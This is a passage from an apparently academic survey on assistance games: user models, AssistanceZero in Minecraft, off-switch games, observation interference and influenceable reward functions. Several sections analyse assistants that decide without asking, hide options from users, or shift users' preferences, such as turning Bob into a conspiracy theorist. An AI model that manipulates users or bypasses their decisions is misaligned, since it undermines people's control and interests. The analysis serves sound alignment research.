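| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

A user who follows advice sometimes, but less than half the time, would be better off without this assistant. The first suggestion leads them away from a safe choice to a place where they need the second suggestion, which they will probably ignore. If alpha is below one half, the assistant should recommend the cafe.

The harm depends on the user deciding at each step whether to follow the advice. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) shows that if a user follows either all of the advice or none of it, the best plan is also the best advice. The evening would then be worth alpha × 1 + (1 − alpha) × 0.5, which is never below 0.5. Presenting the concert and the tram as a single plan may therefore help, if it leads the user to accept both or refuse both.

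Under De Peuter and Kaski's switching rule, this user switches half the time after first picking the wrong tram, because both trams look the same to them. They end up on the right tram three times in four, which makes going to the stop worth 0.5, the same as the cafe. In that model, a suggestion only brings an option to mind. A user who trusted the assistant would also treat the suggestion as evidence that the option is good.

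Dieckow and Murena have their assistant plan around the user's likely response. If it knows how the user behaves and how often they follow advice, its best advice never leaves them worse off on average, because it could always suggest what they would have done anyway. If it doesn't know, it estimates both from the user's actions. The probability of an action that matches the suggestion is

alpha + (1 − alpha) × the chance that the user would have done it anyway,

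so the assistant learns little about alpha from advice that the user hardly needed.

In a simulated grid world, users headed for a target but were drawn to some landmarks and repelled by others. When users followed at most 30 percent of suggestions, an assistant that learned about them from their responses did much better than one that always suggested the best action, and about as well as one that knew the user in advance. Performance suffered most when an assistant greatly overestimated how often the user would follow its advice. In a version where users became less willing to listen and the assistant could stay silent, the learning assistant saved its suggestions for the moments that mattered most.

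In De Peuter and Kaski's model, a refusal is evidence about what the user values. With Dieckow and Murena's constant alpha, the user is as likely to ignore good advice as bad, so a refusal alone is not evidence about the advice's merits. Real users may refuse for both kinds of reason, and neither method has yet been tested with them. An assistant could begin to tell the two kinds of user apart by occasionally suggesting something the user is already known to like but would not have thought of that evening. It could start with suggestions that do no harm if the user follows only some of them, such as a different cafe on the same street.

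## Learning the user model from data for a Minecraft building assistant

Dieckow and Murena simulated users with a formula they wrote themselves. Researchers can instead record people's actions and train a user model to reproduce them. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of user model in Minecraft, a video game where players build things out of blocks, and then tested the resulting assistant with people.

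### A house that only the user can see

The user and the assistant share a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and only the user sees the plan of the house. At each step, each of them can move, place or break a block, or do nothing. They both gain a point for every change that brings the building closer to the plan and lose a point for every change that takes it further away. They cannot talk, so the assistant learns about the plan only from what the user builds and breaks.

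Each location can hold any of ten block types, counting air, so there are more than 10^400 possible plans. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 goals, so an assistant could keep a probability for each. This assistant uses a neural network to estimate the probability of each block type at each location, which takes only 11,000 numbers. The assistant can calculate the expected points for placing a block from these probabilities, because the points depend only on what the plan has at that location. If an empty spot has a 70 percent chance of being stone in the plan and a 30 percent chance of staying empty, placing a stone there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average.

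Separate probabilities don't capture how blocks depend on each other, for example that a wall has the same height along its whole length. The network compensates by re-estimating every location after each move. In one game, the assistant built the walls too high, and when the user broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others.

### Guessing the plan and choosing a move

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that does not plan ahead. The assistant contributed nothing to the house, and the best of many adjusted versions built only 7 percent of it. The researchers think PPO had to learn both to guess the plan and to act on its guess from very noisy rewards. Early in training most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned to leave blocks alone before it could learn to guess the plan.

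AssistanceZero, their own algorithm, separates guessing the plan from choosing a move. It extends AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess and go better than any human. From the history of the game, its network estimates which moves look promising, how many points are still to come, what the plan is and what the user will do next. A tree search then uses these estimates as follows:

1. Pick a move for the assistant that looks good or that the search has rarely tried.
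2. Draw a move for the user from the predicted probabilities.
3. Work out the new state of the building and the expected points.
4. Continue until the search reaches a situation it has not met before, and let the network estimate the value of that situation.
5. Use the total to update the values of the moves that led there, then start again.

In step 3, the search scores the user's move with plan probabilities updated on that move, because the user can see the plan, so their move is evidence about it. It scores the assistant's move with the earlier probabilities, because that move gives no new information about the plan.

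After 100 rounds of search, the assistant favours the moves that the search tried most often. Training then adjusts the network to better match the search results, the true plan and the user's actual actions. When Laidlaw and colleagues paired this assistant with a simulated user, it built 27 percent of the house. The user placed or broke 158 blocks, compared with 200 when working alone, and the share of the plan completed rose from 71 to 80 percent. Turning off the search after training made no difference, so the network had learned what the search provided. A version without memory of earlier moves built nothing useful.

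### Planners, imitators and a combination

The assistant needs millions of steps of practice with a user, too many for a real person, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight user models. Two were planners, trained by reinforcement learning to build houses efficiently. Three were imitators, trained on recordings of five people who built 18 houses, half alone and half with an experienced player's help. The last three combined planning and imitation using a method called piKL, which runs a tree search for moves that earn points but starts from the moves to which an imitator assigns high probability.

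The table shows the two planners and the best model of each of the other kinds. Prediction error is the average of −log(p) for people building alone, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual move.

| User model | Prediction error | Built after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner (PPO) | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| Planner (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
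| Imitator | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Combination | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | | 25% | 80% | 95% |

With natural logarithms, which are standard for this measure, an error of 1.89 means that the imitator typically gave the person's next move a probability of about 15 percent. Guessing at random among the game's roughly 20,000 actions would score about 9.9, so the PPO planner did worse than random guessing. The planner approximates softmax choice with one fixed noise level, and a noisier planner might have predicted people better.

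The imitators predicted single moves best but built too slowly. A small error puts an imitator in a situation missing from the recordings, where it predicts less well, so its errors add up. The search in the combined model keeps this from happening. Laidlaw and colleagues weighted the search partly to match people's building speed, so the close match in the table is not independent evidence for the model.

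An imitator without memory had a higher error than one with memory, 2.13 compared with 1.89. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a model with memory can adjust for differences in skill between players. If so, it infers a hidden state from a player's earlier moves without anyone naming it.

The researchers trained one assistant on each of the eight user models and tested every assistant with all eight. Assistants trained on the combined models did best overall, and those trained on the planners did worst. The comparison somewhat favours the combined models, because three of the eight test users were combined models. These models also plan as though the assistant will do nothing, so unlike the human in the paperclip example, they would not deliberately signal to it through the blocks they place.

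Like Schwarzer and colleagues' training tasks, the recordings avoid the impossibility theorem because the researchers had told the players what to build.

### Building with real people

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the assistant trained with AssistanceZero with two that learned by imitation, using the combined model to simulate the user. One imitator predicted the user's next moves without seeing the plan, much as autocomplete does. The other started with the same training and then learned to copy the experienced helper. The imitators built 2 and 3 percent of the house, while the AssistanceZero assistant built 26 percent. It also reduced the number of times the user placed or broke a block from 245 to 179, while the imitators reduced it by only four or five.

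This comparison partly reflects how much practice each assistant had. The copying assistant learned from recordings of expert help on nine houses, whereas AssistanceZero practised for about eight million simulated steps, which a good user model makes possible. In the comparison, AssistanceZero also played with the same user model it had trained with.

In the stronger test, 16 people each did a practice round and then built the same house four times, in varying order: alone, with the copying assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with an expert human. They did not know who or what was helping them. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the copying assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, the AssistanceZero assistant's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone, on a one-sided test. Several were impressed that it learned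 from corrections.

The study shows that an assistant trained on a few hours of recordings and a great deal of simulation can help strangers build houses it has never seen. The participants didn't try assistants trained with the other seven user models, so we don't know whether the combined model was the best choice for real people.

### Learning the mistakes instead of assuming them

Earlier researchers had studied what happens when the user model is wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An assistant that instead attributes the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. At worst, it would delete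 the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated twelve kinds of user moving around small grids with rewards in some squares. Six chose perfectly or had a bias such as impatience or overconfidence, and the other six were the same users with softmax noise added. A neural network learned how a user turns rewards into moves, and the researchers then used it to infer the rewards from the user's moves. The table shows how much of the available reward an assistant collected by acting on the inferred rewards.

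| What the assistant does | Average over 12 users | Perfect user | User with softmax noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect choice | 67% | 87% | 9% |
| Assumes softmax choice | 80% | 74% | 91% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| Learns the planner, starting from perfect choice | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| Assumes perfect choice and calculates plans exactly | 72% | 98% | 9% |

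The first four assistants used a neural network that plans only approximately. Shah and colleagues concluded that the assistants lost more from this approximation than they gained from learning the user's biases, and the 98 percent in the last row supports that conclusion for a perfect user. But the exact planner did so badly with some of the noisy users that its average was well below that of both learning methods. Exact planning is therefore better only when the assistant already has roughly the right user model.

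Both learning methods need an assumption about the user. One starts by modeling the user as choosing perfectly, which assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want. When Shah and colleagues removed this starting point, the assistant collected only 3 percent of the available reward. The other method needs data from people whose wants are known, as in the Minecraft recordings.

### How far errors in the user model spread

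No user model will be perfect, and *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the inferred wants.

Suppose a user can set a lamp anywhere from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), and the assistant assumes softmax choice. The user likes dim light but greatly overvalues a tiny range of settings next to 1. The user rarely picks a setting in this range because it is so narrow, so the assistant's model is almost exactly right. But if the assistant's only observation falls in that range, it will infer that the user loves bright light. Hong and colleagues show that such a user exists for any finite set of observations, whenever the choices are continuous.

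The construction is contrived, because the quirk has to sit exactly where the assistant happened to look. Under a further condition, Hong and colleagues obtain a reassuring bound:

average squared error in the inferred wants ≤ (2/c) × average error of the user model.

The model's error is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model gives every choice its true probability. The constant c is larger when a small change in the user's wants clearly changes the probabilities of their choices. Because the bound is on the squared distance from the truth, reducing the model's error to a quarter only halves the bound on the distance itself.

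The condition is roughly that as an option becomes more valuable, the user never drops it and later returns to it. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where a sensible user violates this condition. Going up is the best move when the unknown reward is low, because it leads to one goal, and when the reward is high, because it leads to another, but not when the reward is in between.

They also recorded ten people trying to land a simulated spacecraft on a pad whose position the assistant had to infer. The pilots tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained an imitator on these flights and treated it as the true user. They then moved the assistant's model step by step from a near-perfect pilot to the imitator, and the error in the inferred position shrank as the model improved. This is encouraging, but every intermediate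 model was a mixture of the near-perfect pilot and the true user. If the model were wrong in some other way, such as assuming that pilots crash because they are impatient, the error might not shrink so steadily as the model improved.

### Why mistakes can be informative

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows that an assistant with the right user model can often learn more easily from a user who chooses imperfectly than from one who chooses perfectly.

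Noise in a user's choices can help an assistant learn what the user wants, as it did with the film-goers. Chan and colleagues prove that in some choices between two options, a perfect chooser's pick reveals nothing about how much better one option is, while a softmax user's choice probabilities reveal it exactly.

Systematic mistakes can also help an assistant learn what a user values. Suppose a concert across town is worth 4 to someone, and a cafe next door is worth either 1 or nothing. If they consider both, they always go to the concert and reveal nothing about the cafe, but if they only ever consider places on their own street, they go to the cafe if it is worth 1 and otherwise stay at home, so a single evening shows what the cafe is worth to them. But an assistant using a softmax model would again mistake a limit on planning for a preference.

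Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in a driving simulation. A driver wants to merge between two cars, and the assistant has to work out which of four weights the driver puts on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so watching them removed less than 1 percent of the assistant's uncertainty. Watching drivers who planned only three steps ahead removed half of it, because those who cared enough about speed swerved off the road to overtake.

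In small random decision problems, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality that Chan and colleagues simulated could be more informative about what the user wanted than perfect choice. They compared each kind at its most helpful strength, so this does not mean that a typical bias helps. An assistant that wrongly assumed softmax choice sometimes did worse than one that ignored the user's behaviour and kept its prior. Knowing the kind of bias but not its strength was often enough to avoid most of the damage. All the users were simulated, because the researchers would have had no independent record of what real people wanted.

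### A different beta for each kind of answer

When an assistant cannot identify the user's biases, it can at least estimate how noisy the user's choices are. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that the noise depends on what the assistant asks for. Demonstrating a task by steering a robot is harder than saying which of two routes looks better, so demonstrations should have a lower beta than comparisons. Many earlier systems used a beta of 1 for every type of feedback.

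Ghosal and colleagues fitted beta in a calibration phase. They gave the user a known goal, collected the user's demonstrations, comparisons or decisions to stop the robot, and chose the beta that made those responses most probable. The assistant then used that beta to infer unknown goals.

Setting beta too high did more harm than setting it too low. Suppose an assistant is deciding whether its user prefers A to B by 2 units or B to A by 2 units, and the user picks B. The assistant then multiplies its odds that the user prefers B by exp(2 × beta), which is about 1.2 if it assumes a beta of 0.1 and about 400 if it assumes a beta of 3. A user who prefers A and whose real beta is 0.1 will still pick B 45 percent of the time, so an assistant that assumes a beta of 3 will often be almost certain of the wrong answer. An assistant that sets beta too low mostly learns more slowly.

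A fitted beta also helped with some simulated users who had systematic biases, though knowing the bias usually worked much better. The fitted beta worked fairly well for shortsighted users because about the same beta suited them whatever their goal. It didn't help with users who were too optimistic or pessimistic about their luck, since the best beta changed from one goal to the next.

Beta also affects which kind of feedback the assistant should ask for. Demonstrations were the most informative when beta was high, but comparisons were better when it was low, even when beta was the same for both. A demonstrator with a very low beta picks almost at random from everything they could do, and much of that reveals little about their goal. In a comparison, the assistant can choose two options that differ in ways relevant to the goal.

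Seven people tested the method on a grid with slippery controls, which made demonstrations difficult. Fitting beta improved what the assistant learned from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped especially when the assistant could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. The sample is tiny, and the method depends on people sincerely pursuing a goal someone else gave them. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) similarly treats six kinds of feedback, including ratings and corrections, as choices.

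### When the user's wants change every round

In the Minecraft task, the user's plan stays the same until the house is finished, but *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a user whose private state can change every round. The user sees the state and acts, and the assistant sees only the action and responds. Both then receive a reward that depends on the state, the action and the response, and the assistant learns how large the reward was but never sees the state.

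Suppose each evening the user is tired, bored or hungry and presses one of two buttons. The assistant then puts on a film, suggests a walk or orders food. A joint policy specifies which button the user presses in each state and how the assistant responds to each button, so there are 2³ × 3² = 72 joint policies. With ten states, ten buttons and ten responses, there would be 10²⁰, too many to try one by one.

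Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by assistance regret:

alpha × (total reward of the best fixed joint policy in hindsight) − (total reward actually received).

Alpha is the fraction of the best total that the pair aims for. The researchers give both players learning methods that run in a reasonable time and achieve an alpha of 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If the best joint policy would have earned 800 over 1,000 evenings, the target is about 506. Any shortfall from the target grows no faster than about T^(3/4) over T rounds, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero. If the players agree beforehand on a code that translates sequences of the user's actions into policies for the assistant, the total shortfall grows only about as fast as the square root of T.

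The factor comes from diminishing returns. Once one button brings a film, a second button that brings food helps only on evenings when food is better than a film, so each new meaning tends to add less than it would alone. A standard method for such problems closes a fraction 1/k of the remaining gap at each of k steps. This leaves (1 − 1/k)^k of the gap, which is close to 1/e, or 37 percent, when k is large.

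Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a better fraction in general unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt this. That limit applies to the hardest games, so an assistant may do much better in an ordinary one. The limit would remain even if a single program controlled both players, because finding a good joint policy is already hard.

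The user and the assistant are separate players, so they also have to coordinate. In the proposed solution, the user works out a good joint policy from past states and plays their own half of it, while the assistant adapts quickly to whatever the user is doing. The user rarely changes policy, because a user who kept changing what the buttons meant would be much harder to help.

Real users do not run such an algorithm, so the guarantee describes what a very disciplined user and an assistant could achieve together. The guarantee holds for any sequence of user states, including a low mood that lasts for weeks, but only if the sequence is fixed before the first round. It no longer applies if the assistant's responses can change the user's later states, for example because a badly timed suggestion puts them in a worse mood. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on learning to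 assist when the states can depend on earlier rounds.

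## When to defer to a user whose judgement varies

Even with a good user model, an assistant is guessing about the user. It can often ask the user to decide instead, but that only helps if the user judges well at the time.

Suppose friends have invited the user for a weekend away, and the assistant can accept, decline or ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this kind of choice. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human, who knows the action's value, either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The researchers wanted to know when a robot would leave its off switch working, but the game fits any decision an assistant could hand to its user.

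### Why asking a perfect judge never hurts

A user who never errs approves every good action and rejects every bad one. Asking this user therefore avoids the losses the assistant would risk by acting at once and secures the gains it would miss by stopping. Neither benefit can be negative, and both are positive whenever the assistant thinks the action could turn out good or bad. The incentive to ask is the smaller of the two benefits.

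Suppose the weekend is worth 10 to the user with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Accepting without asking is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, declining is worth 0, and asking a user who judges perfectly is worth 6. Asking helps because the user's answer depends on what the weekend is worth. If a computer fault cancelled some trips at random instead, the average would be between 0 and 2.

### When the user can err

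Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the user's yes or no as a softmax choice, so the user sometimes picks the worse answer. If the assistant already knows the value of the action, asking can only introduce mistakes. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it should do and the toddler could not tell whether anything was wrong, so showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. They add that the argument depends on the toddler's limited reasoning and would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

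Most cases fall between the toddler and the perfect judge. If the assistant's beliefs about the value follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the gain from asking, compared with the better of acting and stopping, is

s² × (average slope of the user's yes-probability) − |m| × (chance that the user overrules the assistant's best guess).

The first term is what the assistant gains because the user says yes more often to better actions. The last term is what it would lose if the user overruled it at random. Suppose the assistant expects an outing to be worth 2 and the user's beta is 1. Asking loses about 0.2 if s is 1, so the assistant should go ahead without asking, but it gains about 0.3 if s is 3.

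Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that an assistant did best when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Making it so unsure of itself that it always asked made it less useful, especially when it had many possible actions.

### Five numbers that decide whether to ask

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumptions of normally distributed beliefs and softmax choice. It treats a user who is right with probability p as a perfect chooser whose utility function is the real one with probability p and its opposite otherwise. With only two options, a mistake means picking the worse one, which is what a perfect chooser with reversed wants would do. Modelling mistakes this way allows the use of standard game theory, which assumes that every player is rational.

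The assistant then needs only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the chance that the user answers correctly in each case. If the action is good, the user gets the gain only by answering correctly. If it is bad, the user suffers the loss only by answering wrongly. Writing the loss as a negative number,

value of asking = P(good) × P(right if good) × E[gain] + P(bad) × P(wrong if bad) × E[loss].

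Asking the user first is better than acting without asking when the losses avoided through right answers exceed the gains lost through wrong ones. Asking is worth the same as acting if the user says yes to everything, and the same as stopping if the user says no to everything, as someone might during a bad week. The last term of the theorem as printed contains the chance of a right answer, but it should be the chance of a wrong answer, as in the proof.

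In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that modelling an erring person as someone who minimises their own utility is counterintuitive. I think they are right about the psychology, but it makes no difference for a single yes-or-no question, because only the error rates enter the formula. It would matter with three or more options, since a tired user who misses the best option won't necessarily pick the worst. Their more serious objection is that the assistant in this model never learns from the user's behaviour what the user wants. The five numbers therefore have to come from somewhere else.

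In their alternative, which they develop further in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the user first gives the assistant a record of past choices. The assistant estimates the user's utility function from this record and keeps track of how uncertain each estimate is. It then compares a new action with what the user would otherwise have done, and decides whether to take it, drop it or ask. The user compares the two by their true values plus random noise. The best decision depends on both sides:

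| | Assistant is sure what the user wants | Assistant is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| User never errs | Asking ties with the best alternative | Asking is always best |
| User sometimes errs | Asking is never best | It depends on the sizes of the errors and the uncertainty |

If answering takes the user some effort, the tie in the first cell disappears, and an assistant that is sure should never ask. One that is unsure should ask only if the expected benefit outweighs the effort.

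Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the assistant learned from 30 noisy comparisons. An assistant that kept only a single best estimate of the user's utility function never asked the user. Three others that tracked their uncertainty, two of them only approximately, sometimes did. An assistant that doesn't track its uncertainty will therefore decide without the user even when its estimates are poor.

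### A user who is sometimes exhausted

In these models the user's errors are fresh noise. If the user is equally likely to be right about good and bad weekends, with probability q, asking about the invitation is worth

6q − 4(1 − q) = 10q − 4.

If a user is right 90 percent of the time, asking is worth 5, compared with 2 for accepting without asking. The two options are worth the same when q, the probability that the user is right, is 0.6.

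Now suppose that the user's judgement depends on a hidden state. They are alert 80 percent of the time and exhausted the other 20 percent. They are right with probability 0.95 when alert and 0.3 when exhausted. Suppose also that the friends can wait for an answer until tomorrow, when the user will be alert, but that waiting leaves the user worse off by 0.5.

| What the assistant does | User is alert | User is exhausted | Average |
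|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts without asking | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always asks now | 5.5 | −1 | 4.2 |
| Asks an alert user, accepts for an exhausted one | 5.5 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Asks an alert user, waits for an exhausted one to recover | 5.5 | 5 | 5.4 |

An assistant that knew only the user's average accuracy, 82 percent, would always ask. An assistant that recognises the user is exhausted should accept without asking if it must decide tonight. But if it can wait, it does much better by asking tomorrow, and the user still makes the decision.

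Waiting is only a good idea if the exhaustion passes soon. If each extra day reduces the value of waiting by 0.5, that value is 5.5 minus half the expected number of days, which is below 2 when the expected wait is longer than seven days. The low moods in the earlier hidden Markov model lasted ten days on average. By these numbers, the assistant should accept the invitation by itself when the user is in such a mood.

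An exhausted user who is right 30 percent of the time also does worse than one who refuses everything. Always refusing would be right 40 percent of the time, because 40 percent of weekends are bad. To do worse than that, the user has to refuse good weekends more often than bad ones, perhaps because the most enjoyable weekends also sound the most tiring.

### Misread states and the user's right to decide

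If an assistant mistakes an alert user for an exhausted one and accepts without asking, the user loses 5.5 − 2 = 3.5. Asking an exhausted user leaves them 2 − (−1) = 3 worse off than accepting would. The assistant should therefore accept without asking only if it is at least 54 percent sure that the user is exhausted. If exhausted users are four times as likely as alert ones to reply slowly, a slow reply raises the probability of exhaustion from 20 to 50 percent, which is still too low.

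Postponing the question requires much less evidence that the user is exhausted. It makes an alert user worse off by 0.5 and an exhausted one better off by 6, so it is worthwhile when the probability of exhaustion is above about 8 percent. The assistant should therefore wait even without a slow reply to suggest exhaustion, as long as it can count on the user being alert tomorrow.

Waiting until tomorrow to ask also protects the user if the assistant has overestimated the chance that they would enjoy the weekend. If that chance is 40 percent instead of 60, accepting without asking is worth −2, while asking tomorrow is still worth 3.

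These calculations leave out who makes the decision, and including it could change the results a lot. For instance, if being bypassed bothers the user by the equivalent of 3 units or more, accepting on behalf of an exhausted user is never better than asking them. The calculations would even support asking the exhausted user and then doing the opposite of what they say, which would be right 70 percent of the time and worth 3 units, though few people would want an assistant that did this.

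The 30 percent figure also depends on a standard of what is right, which here is the alert user's judgement. As with mood, the assistant cannot tell from the record of choices whether an exhausted user's refusal is a mistake. The user can help by giving instructions while alert, such as "don't ask me about trips after ten at night". An assistant that waits until morning is then doing what the user asked, instead of judging for itself that the user is unfit to decide.

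A user can also look unreliable without making any mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues point out that someone who has to choose between options they can't compare may choose differently each time. A quiet weekend with a parent and a loud one with friends might be two such options. An assistant that assumes the user has a single utility function would treat the changes as noise, and might then stop asking about the choices the user finds hardest and most wants to make themselves.

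### When each side knows something the other doesn't

So far we have assumed that the user knows what the action is worth. In practice, the user and the assistant may each know something the other doesn't. The assistant may know that the hotel is on a building site, while the user knows that they are tired of these friends. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, shows that in such cases an assistant acting in the user's interests should sometimes act without asking, even if the user reasons perfectly.

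In their example, the user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant writes code to delete the files, and only the assistant knows whether it is legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and leaving the code unused is worth 0.

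| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell whether the code is legacy or modern. The user's best rule is then to agree only on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The improvement comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which the user would have turned down because the code might have been modern.

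Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always ask without loss if it knows nothing relevant that the user doesn't, and never needs to ask if the user knows nothing relevant that it doesn't. Between these extremes, giving either of them better information never lowers the best result they can achieve together, but it can make the assistant ask less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant asks about both kinds of code when the user sees only the first digit of the version number. When the user sees the whole number, the assistant asks about only one kind, and the average result rises from 1 to 1.33. If the assistant can tell the user everything it knows, it can always leave the decision to them, but if it can send only a short message, it may ask less.

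An assistant that asks the user may also influence the answer through what it shows them. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) defines an action as interference if it gives the user less information than another action with otherwise identical effects. For example, suppose a user picks one of ten versions of a program from a list, and only the assistant knows which are compatible with the user's other software. If the assistant cannot send messages, its best move is to hide the incompatible versions.

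The researchers prove that an assistant never needs to interfere in this sense if it has no private information or can tell the user everything it knows, as long as the user responds in the best way. They also prove that interference is never necessary if we judge the assistant's whole policy instead of each act. A user who knows the policy can work out from the shortened list which versions are compatible, and so learns more from it than from the full list.

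The assistant may have a reason to hide things from a user who chooses by softmax, even when it has no private information. Suppose one of two settings is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual page identifies the better setting and gives the difference in value, while a short summary only identifies the better setting. With the summary, the user compares an expected 4 with 0 and, at a beta of 1, gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, the user averages 3.86, because they often choose wrongly when the difference is only 1.

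This does not show that tired people need shorter texts, because the same formula favours the manual at a beta of 0.1, by 2.60 to 2.40. Softmax also leaves out the effort of reading, which is the usual reason for giving a tired person a summary.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a user choosing among five products, with an assistant that could hide some of them. When the user chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide all but one, even though the assistant knew less about the products than the user did. Under this policy the assistant makes the decision, although the user still appears to choose.

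### When the assistant changes the user's state

The assistant in the weekend example can only wait for the exhaustion to pass. A real assistant may also affect how tired, trusting or satisfied its user is. Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, propose including this influence in the user model. In their POMDP, the hidden state includes the person's trust, expectations and comfort. Each action changes both the task and the person, and even doing nothing can reduce trust. The reward combines task progress with the person's satisfaction, so a robot might slow down to regain a user's trust.

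Satisfaction depends partly on expectations, so there is a danger that an assistant could please its user by misleading them. It could describe a concert worth 5 as though it were worth 3, so that the user is pleasantly surprised. Tsoi and colleagues accept that any agent able to influence people for the better can manipulate them by the same means. They argue that modelling this influence at least makes it possible to limit it, for example by capping how fast the agent may change a person's trust, but they have not built such a safeguard.

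Their evidence so far is a small study in which students were told to steer a robot dog either competently or incompetently. Competence ratings from observers who did not know the instruction correlated with it at 0.69, so people can evidently tell when a robot is moving badly. The study did not test whether a robot can learn to manage someone's trust, or whether the person would be better off if it did.

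Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine what happens when an assistant can change what its user wants. In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who would hate this at first (−100). Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further one at 100. His total satisfaction is zero after two steps and positive after three, so a system that maximises this total will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if a person can become permanently easier to satisfy on average, a system that maximises satisfaction over a long enough period will always have an incentive to change them.

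Planning over shorter periods does not fully solve the problem, because clickbait pleases people at once and disappoints them later. Going by what the person wanted at the start is not enough either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that served only his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

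They compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| The person at the start | Can lock in old wants, or lead to a life the person comes to hate |
| The person as they would have become without the assistant | Gives up on helping them change for the better, and some bad influence remains |
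| The person at each moment, provided the assistant doesn't alter how they change | May leave the assistant with almost nothing to do |
| The person now, ignoring the future | Still rewards clickbait |
| One chosen version of the person | Someone has to choose the version, and bad influence remains possible |
| Every version the person could become, all of whom must do at least as well as with no assistant | May rule out everything except doing nothing |

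In another example, a woman with health problems tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to help her order fast food. If she is just exhausted, the case resembles the weekend invitation. The assistant can wait, and when she recovers she can say whether it was right to refuse. If her views have changed for good, she will not return to the ones behind her first instruction. And if the assistant itself soothed her worries about her health because that made her easier to please, her later satisfaction is poor evidence that it served her well.

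Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, the last answer in the table, would rule out converting Bob, since his original self would be worse off. It would probably allow an assistant to tell its user that the tram strike is over, because both a user who loves going out and one who prefers the sofa can use or ignore the news. It would give less guidance on whether to encourage a user who has stayed in all week to go out again, if that might change how they want to spend their evenings.

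## What chat assistants infer about a user's state

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict text. Unlike the assistants described so far, it has no separate user model that researchers can inspect. Any assumptions about how people choose are implicit in what the network learned, so researchers have to identify them by asking the assistant to predict or explain people's choices.

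### Do language models expect people to choose well?

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. In the first test, they asked most of the models to predict which of two gambles people would choose in 9,831 problems. A problem might offer $5 for certain or a 60 percent chance of $10. The second option is worth $6 on average, but many people take the $5.

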